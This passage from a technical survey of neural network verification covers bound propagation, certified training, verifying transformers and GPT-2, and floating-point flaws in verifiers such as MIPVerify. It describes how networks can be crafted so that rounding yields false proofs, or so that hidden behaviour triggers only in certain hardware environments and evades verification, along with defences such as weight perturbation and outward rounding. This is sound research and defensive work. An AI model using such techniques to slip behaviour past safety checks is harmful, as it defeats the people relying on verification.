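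Other techniques reduce the number of splits. α,β-CROWN can add cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several neurons. In the example, the inequality ReLU(2x) ≥ ReLU(x) would prove f(x) ≥ 0.1 without splitting. Clip-and-Verify, a technique new in 2025, removes parts of a case that the verifier has already shown to be free of counterexamples and tightens the neurons' ranges in what remains. Its developers reported in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it could reduce the problem size and total running time by more than half for one family of control problems. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* instead uses a bound propagation pass to learn which neurons' states imply others, and passes these implications to a logic solver. This solved more unsat instances on all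 four sets and took at most 6% of the running time.

### What bounds cannot do without splitting

Optimising the slopes can improve the bound only up to a limit. Suppose a verifier replaces each undecided ReLU, separately from the others, with a convex set that contains its graph. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The points (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) all lie on the ReLU's graph, so the set must contain the whole triangle with those corners. The verifier's bound therefore cannot be better than the one it would get from the triangle.

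In the example, the point (0, ½) is halfway between two points on the graph of ReLU(x), (−1, 0) and (1, 1), so every convex relaxation of that neuron has to allow it. The relaxation of ReLU(2x) has to allow the correct value at x = 0, which is 0, so the output can be 0 − ½ + 0.1 = −0.4. A method that relaxes each neuron separately therefore cannot prove a lower bound above −0.4, which α-CROWN already reaches with a slope of ¼. Any improvement requires a split or a constraint that links the two neurons. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) identified the same weakness in earlier optimisation-based verifiers, which treated each neuron independently. Its method keeps some of the links between neurons by using zonotopes, shapes that describe several neurons in terms of shared variables.

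How loose the bounds are depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. For example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 equals ReLU(x) + 0.1 for every x, and if a network computes it in the second form, even interval bounds are exact. However, for some functions, no network with one hidden layer has tight bounds.

For a network with one input and one hidden layer, interval bounds give an output range at least as wide as the sum of all the output's rises and falls. Each hidden neuron's value only rises or only falls as the input increases, so the width of its range over a long interval is the sum of the widths over the interval's parts. The width of the output's interval range adds up in the same way, and over each part it must be at least as large as the change in the output. If a function rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0, its interval range is therefore at least 2 wide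 for any choice of weights, although its true range is 1 wide.

Convex relaxations of single neurons give a loose upper bound on max(x, y), where x and y are between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 1, but the bound is at least 1.5 for any network with one hidden layer that computes this function. The function bends upwards along the line x = y, so some neurons with positive output weights must switch on exactly there. At the corner (1, 1), their inputs are 0, the middle of their ranges, and the top edge of each neuron's triangle is too high by half the neuron's largest value. These errors add up to at least 0.5. In both examples, a second hidden layer could remove the excess for the full input region, but the bounds would still be loose on smaller regions.

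### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training makes use of the fact that some networks have tighter bounds than others. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on the training data. Adversarial training uses the loss on perturbed inputs that an attack has found, which may understate the worst case. Certified training uses an upper bound on the loss over the whole region around each input, so the weights change in a way that makes the bound itself smaller. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the best current methods take this bound from intervals, even though intervals are so loose. One of these methods, MTL-IBP, minimises

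w × (certified loss) + (1 − w) × (adversarial loss).

A larger w tends to give a network with stronger guarantees and lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

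| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
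| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. At radius 2/255, the wide network has the higher standard accuracy but a certified accuracy almost six percentage points lower. If all the other tasks ended in a verdict, the correctly classified images with counterexamples make up about 11% of the test set for each network, and the two networks differ mainly in their timeouts. Some of the 1,433 unresolved images may well be robust, so the lower certified accuracy doesn't mean that the wide network is less robust. At radius 8/255, timeouts are rare and counterexamples affect about 20% of the test images, so a faster verifier would raise certified accuracy by little more than one point, and larger gains would require better networks.

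Earlier results for another MTL-IBP network also show that splitting matters more at the small radius. In figures that Kaulen and colleagues collected from the literature, bounds without splitting certified 51.35% of the images at 2/255, and complete verification raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, complete verification raised it from 34.64% to 35.44%.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled. After careful tuning, one network trained with plain interval bounds, the oldest of these methods, reached 52.59% standard accuracy and 35.09% certified accuracy. A tuned MTL-IBP network reached 55.29% and 34.49%. They also found that published results are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, the trade-off between the two accuracies was worse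 for every method at 2/255.

Verification is slow even for these small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports about seven hours to train a CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255 and about three days to certify it. A long time limit may add little, however. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced theirs from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at this radius fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the same networks still offered the best trade-offs. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

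### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, more than a thousand times as many. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because the number of inputs that can vary matters too. The competition's second-largest network had 68 million parameters but only five inputs. There were only 18 questions about VGG-16, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values.

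Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Standard implementations of bound propagation must keep the weights and the lines' coefficients on one graphics processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Vorobyov and Ilyushin are adapting α,β-CROWN's software to divide this data among several processors, as developers do when training large models.

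Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are also harder to bound. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, then apply the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division. A verifier has to relax all of these operations. The competition's ViT benchmark uses two vision transformers that the α,β-CROWN team deliberately made shallow and narrow, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bounds transformers using an idea similar to the adjustable slopes α. Its method verifies many instances that earlier methods cannot, and the advantage grows with network depth.

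Text inputs are sequences of tokens (words or parts of words), and the number of possible sequences creates a further problem. The 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model and see its outputs may have to try every sequence. Bound propagation avoids this by using the model's weights. It can enclose many inputs in one region of embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), although most points in such a region don't correspond to any text.

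Two papers from September 2026 apply this approach to GPT-2. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verified how closely simpler, more interpretable networks imitate parts of the model when synonyms replace words in the input. It treated one layer at a time because current verifiers do not scale to the full model. For each layer, it enclosed the values produced by a collection of perturbed sentences, but did not propagate the full set of possible sentences from the input. The proofs hold for the enclosed region, but another combination of synonyms could produce values outside it.

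*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analysed a complete GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, to check whether its most likely next token stays the same under small changes to the embeddings. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 had certified 54%, but tests revealed unsound results, so the factor was raised to 2. No unsound result appeared in 450 further checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. These checks are encouraging, but the certificates are not proofs, because the factor was chosen by testing. The developers of NeuralSAT, another verifier in the competition, are also working on language models, and Ladner and colleagues cite their 2026 paper *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*.

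Statistical methods can handle much larger networks because they only need to run the network, but they give a different kind of guarantee. In randomised smoothing, a program runs the classifier on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the most common label has a probability p greater than ½, no change to the input with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 0.58. The theorem is exact, but the program estimates p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, such as one in a thousand. The certificate also applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network. Some competition tools offer another statistical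 method, conformal prediction. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version scales to larger networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

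## MIPVerify: rounding errors inside the verifier

MIPVerify translates a network and a property into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, presented it as a complete verifier. It was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a digit's label. The translation is correct in exact arithmetic, but the solver rounds, and two later studies showed that MIPVerify could return false proofs. Other verifiers share the problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several others among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in their own computation.

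### One neuron as four inequalities

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Let z be a neuron's input, with a range from l to u, and let y be its output. If the range includes both signs, MIPVerify adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a force the output y to be 0, and y ≥ z then restricts the input z to 0 or less. If a = 1, y ≥ z and y ≤ z force y to equal z, and y ≥ 0 restricts z to 0 or more. Together the two cases are exactly the ReLU. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities would describe the triangle that limits α-CROWN. The solver starts from this relaxation and removes the looseness by branching on the values of a.

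A neuron whose range has only one sign needs no such variable, so MIPVerify tightens the ranges before it calls the solver. It computes interval bounds first, then solves linear programs for tighter ones only where the sign is still undecided. In one digit classifier trained to be provably robust, this left an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs undecided. The values of l and u also affect the running time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two magnitudes, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

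The remaining constraints describe the allowed inputs and require some wrong label to score higher than the correct one, so any solution is a counterexample. If the solver reports that the problem is infeasible (has no solution), MIPVerify reports the property as proved. For the same classifier and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 4.38% of the images in the MNIST test set of handwritten digits and certified the rest, in about ten hours on eight processors. A projected gradient descent attack had found counterexamples for only 4.11%.

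### What the solver counts as a solution

MIPVerify usually uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that computes in double precision. Because of rounding, a computed solution seldom satisfies every constraint exactly, so Gurobi accepts small violations. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the default tolerance is 10⁻⁶ for a constraint and 10⁻⁵ for the distance between an integer variable and the nearest whole number.

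For a ReLU, this means a = 0.000009 counts as 0. Because y ≤ u·a, a neuron that should output 0 can then output up to 0.00009 if u = 10, and up to 9 if u = 1,000,000. Tight ranges therefore limit this error as well as improving speed.

Tolerances of this kind make the solver too permissive, which can lead to a false counterexample. It is more dangerous for the solver to report that a feasible problem is infeasible, because MIPVerify treats this result as a proof. According to Gurobi, this can happen when a variable ranges up to 10¹⁰, because a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ then requires more digits than double precision has, and the solver may reject the true optimum. It can also happen when Gurobi simplifies the problem before solving it and fixes a variable at the end of its range, which removes the tolerance for that variable. The same problem may then be feasible without the simplifications and infeasible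 with them.

The manual shows the effect of scale on a linear program with 2,172 variables. It multiplies the variables by random factors, which in theory changes only their units. With factors of up to 10⁷ in either direction, Gurobi still finds the right optimum, but warns that its solution violates the constraints. With factors of up to 10⁸, Gurobi stops almost at once and reports that the problem is "infeasible or unbounded". ReLU networks allow the same change of units. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 doesn't change the network's function, but it does change the numbers the solver works with.

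Stricter tolerances don't remove the danger. Gurobi doesn't allow either tolerance to be set below 10⁻⁹, and it warns in *FeasibilityTol* and *IntFeasTol* that tight settings can greatly increase the solver's work. Tight settings can also cause false proofs. AIMMS, whose modelling software can call Gurobi, warns in *GUROBI General Feasibility* that with too low a tolerance the solver may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible. For mixed-integer problems, there is also no simple way to check the result afterwards. Gurobi says in *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* that it cannot prove mathematically that the solution it returns is optimal, so even a verifier that is complete in theory relies on answers that the solver's makers don't guarantee.

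### Searching along the boundary

Researchers had noticed occasional wrong answers from Reluplex and MIPVerify on large benchmarks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to look for them systematically. They trained two small classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they picked 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust.

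For most images, the correct label leads the others by far more than any rounding error, even in the worst case. Jia and Rinard therefore looked for images where the lead almost disappears:

1. They dimmed the image by multiplying all its pixel values by a factor. By calling MIPVerify repeatedly, they looked for a factor at which it still reported a proof, although it found a counterexample at a factor less than 10⁻⁷ lower.
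2. Within the allowed distance of this dimmed image, they used MIPVerify again to find the image on which the correct label's lead was smallest. By the verifier's calculation, the lead was still just above zero.
3. They made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this second image and ran the actual network on each result. They kept a change if it reduced the lead, and stopped after 1,000 rounds.

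If the lead fell below zero, the network misclassified an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Such borderline images exist for practically every network. The smallest lead changes continuously with the input, so it passes through zero on any path from a robust image to a non-robust one. Some images therefore lie close enough to the boundary for rounding errors to matter, however small the errors are.

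Jia and Rinard ran each network with five implementations of its convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch. Each implementation had its own rounding errors, so the third step was repeated for each. The table gives the number of successes out of 32:

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
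| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd's method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. In many of the failures, MIPVerify had timed out before the search got close to the boundary, so the failures are not evidence that the other proofs were sound. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the running network's lead was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ after the second step. In 18 of these, the network misclassified the image before any random changes.

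Jia and Rinard chose borderline images, so these results don't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false. But an attacker who controls the input can choose such images too. The experiment doesn't show whether the failures came from rounding in the verifier or in the networks. MIPVerify calculated in double precision and the networks in single precision, so even a flawless proof about the exact network could have failed this test.

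### Why CROWN did better

Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the same MNIST images. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images and none of the dimmed ones, whereas MIPVerify had reported proofs for all 64.

CROWN avoids a false proof here because its bounds are loose. Suppose its lower bound on the lead is always 0.05 too low. An original image whose lead never falls below 0.3 gets a bound of 0.25 and is verified. A dimmed image whose smallest lead is 10⁻⁷ gets a bound of about −0.05, so CROWN returns "unknown". Rounding would have to raise that bound by 0.05 to cause a false proof. MIPVerify computes the minimum itself, so an error of 10⁻⁷ is enough to cause one.

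This protection is accidental, and it disappears when every ReLU is provably on or provably off, because CROWN then approximates nothing and has no slack. Jia and Rinard built such a network, which CROWN verified as robust, and found counterexamples on all five implementations.

Murray tested whether loose bounds protect another incomplete method, Lipschitz-based certification, which bounds how fast a network's outputs can change with its inputs. The certifier computes in exact fractions, so only the network rounded. For three ordinarily trained classifiers, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none for test images at the radii used in practice. After he altered the weights to magnify rounding, the certifier issued false certificates for ordinary test images at those radii. Loose bounds seem to protect adequately against accidental rounding errors,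 but not against someone who designs the network to exploit rounding.

### A sum that should be 1

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that the verifier's own rounding can be at fault. They built a tiny network for which MIPVerify's verdict is wrong even when the network is evaluated in exact arithmetic. The network has one input, between 0 and 1, and two possible labels. The label depends on a neuron that receives ω and −ω, where ω is a huge number, and has a bias of 1. The neuron's highest value is ω − ω + 1 = 1.

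The network's implementation adds the bias last and gets 1. But if the solver adds 1 to ω first and ω exceeds 2⁵³, rounding removes the 1 and the neuron's value is 0. The solver then finds that the whole input range has the same label. MIPVerify's users can't easily prevent this, because solvers rearrange problems by their own rules, which are often trade secrets.

Zombori and colleagues drew 500 random values between −15 and −2 for the slope of the network's transition from one label to the other. They combined each slope with every power of two from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰ as ω, which gave 8,500 networks, and ran MIPVerify on all of them with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK as solvers. Every network had a counterexample, but MIPVerify always reported that there was none.

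This error can change the result even when the input isn't borderline, because the neuron's value is wrong by 1 and later layers can multiply that by any number. A network can therefore pass verification even if it contains behaviour that appears only on certain inputs.

The result also shows that MIPVerify can't be fixed by giving it slack like CROWN's, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard had warned that nobody can say how much slack is enough. In the tests by Zombori and colleagues, the verifier was already searching the entire input range, so a larger radius would not have helped.

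### Changing the weights slightly

Zombori and colleagues proposed a defence that needs little computation: changing every weight at random by a tiny fraction of its size before verification. With a fraction of up to 10⁻⁹ and ω = 2⁵⁴, the two large contributions typically differ by millions, so it no longer matters whether the 1 is lost to rounding. The difference is equally likely to be negative or positive. If it is negative, the neuron is always off, which removes the hidden behaviour. If it is positive, the neuron's output is large enough for the solver to detect.

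They tested the defence on the changed networks that still showed the behaviour. With Gurobi, MIPVerify now gave the right answer for all of the tiny networks. For an MNIST classifier with the same fault, it found the problem on 75.85% of the test images with changes of up to 10⁻³, on 91.03% with 10⁻⁶ and on 98.3% with 10⁻⁹. The accuracy of a classifier without the fault stayed at 98.11% for changes of up to 10⁻⁵, and at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ MIPVerify's result was unchanged for every test image.

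The defence requires a few extra verification runs, because a single random change may happen to switch the behaviour off. Ten independent changes would all do so only about once in a thousand times. Alternatively, an authority could approve the changed network instead of the original. The defence removes one known fault but does not rule out others, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible. It would not have helped with the dimmed images either, because those networks ran in single precision, where rounding erases a relative change of 10⁻⁹ in a weight.

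### Rounding outwards

A more principled repair is to keep an interval for every intermediate result, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. For ω = 2⁵⁴, the neighbouring double-precision numbers are 4 apart, so ω + 1 becomes the interval from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁵⁴ + 4. Subtracting ω leaves the interval from 0 to 4, which contains the true value, 1, so the verifier can't conclude that the neuron is off. For ω = 2⁷⁰, the final interval would extend from 0 to 262,144. The verifier may then return "unknown", but it can't return a false proof.

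How much this costs depends on whose rounding the intervals have to cover. Murray measured it for GPUPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds much as CROWN does, but rounds them outwards. Covering only the verifier's own double-precision arithmetic cost no certificates at all. Covering a network that runs in double precision cost none either. The loss came with networks in single precision. The version of GPUPoly made for them certified 90.46% of the MNIST images but at most 0.02% on each of four other data sets. Murray then modified the double-precision version to allow for most, but not all, of the network's single-precision rounding. The table compares it with his own certifier (certified accuracy in per cent; Fashion MNIST consists of pictures of clothing, and the two EMNIST sets of handwritten characters):

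| Data set | GPUPoly, exact network | GPUPoly, single precision | Murray, exact network | Murray, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding to every product it computes, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. Murray's certifier adds a single allowance to the final margin. Most of GPUPoly's loss therefore seems to come from how it accounts for rounding errors rather than from the errors themselves. The comparison somewhat favours Murray's method, because the networks were trained for Lipschitz-based certificates. Neither tool certified anything for half-precision (16-bit) networks.

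GPUPoly and Murray's certifier are both incomplete. A complete verifier has to round outwards throughout its search, and nobody has yet made that practical for larger networks. Murray notes that FMIPVerify, a 2024 verifier that applies the idea to mixed-integer programs, was tested only on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot proposed a different approach in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. Their program, JET, is a continuous constraint solver that needs no on/off variables, because it treats y = max(0, z) directly as a relation between two intervals. It narrows the intervals forwards from the inputs and backwards from the assumption that the property fails. If an interval becomes empty, the current box of inputs contains no counterexample. Otherwise, JET runs the network on the midpoint of the box. If that isn't a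 counterexample, it halves the box along its widest side and repeats the process on each half. It gives up on boxes narrower than 10⁻⁶ and then answers "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere. JET rounds all its intervals outwards, on both graphics cards and ordinary processors.

JET gave no wrong answers in its first test, but it solved only two of nine problems from a VNN-COMP benchmark. It found counterexamples for those two and timed out on the other seven, with a limit of five minutes per problem. PyRAT, an existing verifier, rounds outwards only on ordinary processors, because PyTorch doesn't let it choose the rounding direction on graphics cards. With outward rounding, it solved one of the nine problems. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time spent repeatedly switching the processor between rounding directions.

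Tsao and Talbot had switched off the other verifiers' separate searches for counterexamples. Without these searches, α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT both reported false proofs for the two problems for which JET found counterexamples. Tsao and Talbot attribute such errors to rounding. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the runs in higher precision, so an ordinary bug could also be the cause.

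### Exact fractions

The last option is to avoid rounding by calculating with fractions. Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so an exact solver can use a network's weights unchanged. In 2020, Jia and Rinard thought such solvers unlikely to be fast enough for networks, but the solvers have since improved. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs in SCIP, a free solver. This mode uses no tolerances and can record its steps for a separate program to check. To save time, it does much of its work in floating point with outward rounding, and solves a linear program in exact fractions only when the floating-point bounds fail or the decision is close.

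On a standard collection of optimisation problems, with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 instances and SCIP's normal mode solved 342. The exact mode was about 11 times slower on the instances that at least one version of the solver could finish. This is close to the factor of ten or more that Katz and colleagues had estimated for Reluplex. The difference will probably shrink, because many of SCIP's techniques don't yet work in exact mode. When Hojny and colleagues switched these off in the normal mode too, the exact mode was only 2.6 to 3.6 times slower. They didn't run these tests on neural networks, however, and they warn that the slowdown varies enormously from problem to problem.

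In one test from network verification, exact arithmetic took thousands of times longer than double precision and was barely more accurate. Lipschitz-based certification needs a bound on how much each layer can magnify its input. Computing these bounds in exact fractions for a CIFAR-10 classifier took tens of hours. Murray computed them in 19.5 seconds by using double precision and keeping track of the rounding error, and his bounds agreed with the exact ones to about ten digits.

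Jia and Rinard also pointed out that an exact solver is not enough if the verifier rounds while it prepares the problem. They asked for exact arithmetic in that step too, including for the ranges l and u. The ranges don't need to be exact, however, because the four inequalities describe a ReLU correctly for any range that contains all of its possible inputs. Rounding the ranges outwards is enough.

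Their other objection, that the running network still rounds, is harder to answer. If the tiny network of Zombori and colleagues ran on a machine that added 1 to ω first, its neuron would output 0, and a verifier with perfect arithmetic would be wrong about it. Jia and Rinard suggest making the network and the verifier agree by restricting neuron values to multiples of some number s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁, so that every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the accumulated rounding error stays below half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple restores the exact value, whatever the order of the operations. However, developers have to train and run their networks under this restriction, and researchers knew much less about training such networks to be robust than about training ordinary ones.

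## The verified network and the network that runs

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic, or otherwise handles its own rounding correctly, gives true bounds on the network as a function of real numbers. But the machine that runs the network also rounds, so the deployed network can produce an output outside those bounds. For this reason, Szász and colleagues argue that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of guarantees the safety of deployed networks.

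### Two verification problems

The theoretical problem is to prove that the exact, real-number output f(x) is at least 0 for every x in D. In the deployed problem, the output also depends on the environment E, which includes the number format, the order of operations, the hardware, the software libraries and any randomness in scheduling. This randomness can make the same input give several outputs, and the verifier has to prove that all of them are at least 0.

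A theoretically sound verifier can return false proofs for the deployed problem, and a practically sound one can return them for the theoretical problem. Suppose D contains a single input and E always performs the same operations. Running the network once then solves the deployed problem completely. But if the output is very close to 0, the exact value may have the opposite sign.

### How a correct interval misses the output

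Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrates the problem with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1, computed in double precision. The exact answer is 2⁵³ + 2, but the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, so the result depends on the order:

| Order | Computed result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | only 2⁵³ + 2 |

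In the first order, the computer adds each 1 separately and loses it to rounding. Neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart just above 2⁵³, so the interval widens at each step, first to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and then to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4]. In the second order, nothing needs rounding, so the interval is a single point.

Suppose the verifier uses the second order and the deployed network uses the first. The verifier's interval contains the exact sum and is as tight as possible, but it doesn't contain the deployed network's output, 2⁵³. A single case like this is enough to show that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, which Szász and colleagues prove for interval analysis and its variants.

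Interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and number format, and rounds outwards. Suppose the network adds two numbers, each of which lies in the verifier's interval for it. Their exact sum lies between the sum of the two lower ends and the sum of the two upper ends. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's rounded sum lies between the lower sum rounded down and the upper sum rounded up, which are the ends of the verifier's next interval. The same reasoning applies to every later operation. If the verifier uses a different order, its intermediate values no longer correspond to the network's, and the argument fails.

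A more precise verifier can even do worse, because its bounds may exclude the deployed network's output. A network running in single precision rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. A verifier that uses double precision computes an interval containing only the exact result, 2²⁴ + 1, so it misses the network's output. Exact fractions would give the same interval.

Symbolic methods, such as CROWN's backward pass, have a further weakness because they collect terms before evaluating them, so they don't follow the network's order of operations even when it is known. Suppose x lies between 0.5 and 1, and a network in double precision computes a = x + 2⁵³ and then y = a − 2⁵³. A symbolic method cancels the large numbers and finds y = x, so y is at least 0.5. But the computer rounds a to 2⁵³ for every such x and outputs 0. Rounding the coefficients outwards would not help, because the cancellation is exact. Plain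 interval arithmetic in the network's order gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, which is loose but contains the output.

### Networks that react to their environment

Szász and colleagues built adversarial networks that behave normally in one environment and differently in another. Some react to the number format, for example 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers. Others react to the order of summation, which may change when a network moves from an ordinary processor to a graphics card. The verifier's calculation matches the normal behaviour, so the verifier proves a property that the network violates in the other environment. They tested several well-known verification methods, and all were vulnerable.

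In the attack by Zombori and colleagues, the hidden behaviour appeared only on certain inputs, but here, as Murray points out, the trigger is the environment. Developers who test such a network on their own machines may therefore find nothing wrong, however many inputs they try.

Szász summarises the result by saying that no existing neural network verifier is floating-point sound. Murray disagrees and lists several verifiers as sound for the network's floating-point execution, including FMIPVerify and ERAN, the toolkit that contains GPUPoly. They may disagree partly because they define the environment differently. A verifier can be sound for a specified kind of execution, such as single precision with standard rounding, and still fail on a machine that departs from that specification. Murray accepts this and notes that such a mismatch undermines any verifier, including his own.

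### Where the differences come from

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the mismatch between the ONNX model that a verifier analyses and the program that actually runs. The effect occurs in ordinary software, even without an attacker. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, describe a clothing classifier that labels the same picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor.

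They also ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms, all with the same version of TensorFlow. For a fixed model and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different lists of output probabilities. Across the 64 platforms without a graphics card, each model gave between 3 and 16 different results, but each platform always repeated its own result. On the 11 platforms with a graphics card, 39 of 99 outputs changed between runs on the same platform.

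#### Sums in parallel

Modern processors have instructions that work on several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight single-precision numbers, and a 512-bit instruction handles sixteen. A program that adds a long list with eight running totals groups the terms differently from one with sixteen, so the rounding errors differ. Schlögl and colleagues grouped processors by identical results and found that the groups matched the instructions the processors supported.

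The number of cores also affects the result. Nine types of processor gave five different results with two cores each, but only three with 16 cores, because each core's share of the work had become too small for the widest instructions. Using the same type of processor for verification and deployment therefore does not guarantee the same result if the number of cores differs.

On graphics cards, parallel threads may add their contributions to a total in whatever order they finish. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured the effect on a sum of 1,000 products whose exact value is 0. Over 1,000 identical runs on a graphics card, the result varied by about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. When they simulated other orders, it varied by about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the 1,000 runs did not reveal the worst case.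 Other programs running on the same card also changed the order.

These figures are for double precision, where the rounding error in a sum of 1,000 products is at most about 10⁻¹³ times the sum of their magnitudes. So either the products were large or some step ran in lower precision. For numbers near 1, the variation should be much smaller.

Schlögl and colleagues saw no effect from the order in which threads finished. Once they had accounted for the choice of algorithm, all their outputs were repeatable. The two results are compatible, because only some operations add their terms in the order that threads finish. Graph neural networks, which Shanmugavelu and colleagues also studied, use such operations heavily.

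#### Convolution algorithms

The main cause of variation on graphics cards was the choice of convolution algorithm. A program can compute a convolution directly, as a matrix multiplication, by Winograd's method or with Fourier transforms. These all give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but Winograd's method and Fourier transforms first convert the inputs and weights into another form, which adds rounding errors.

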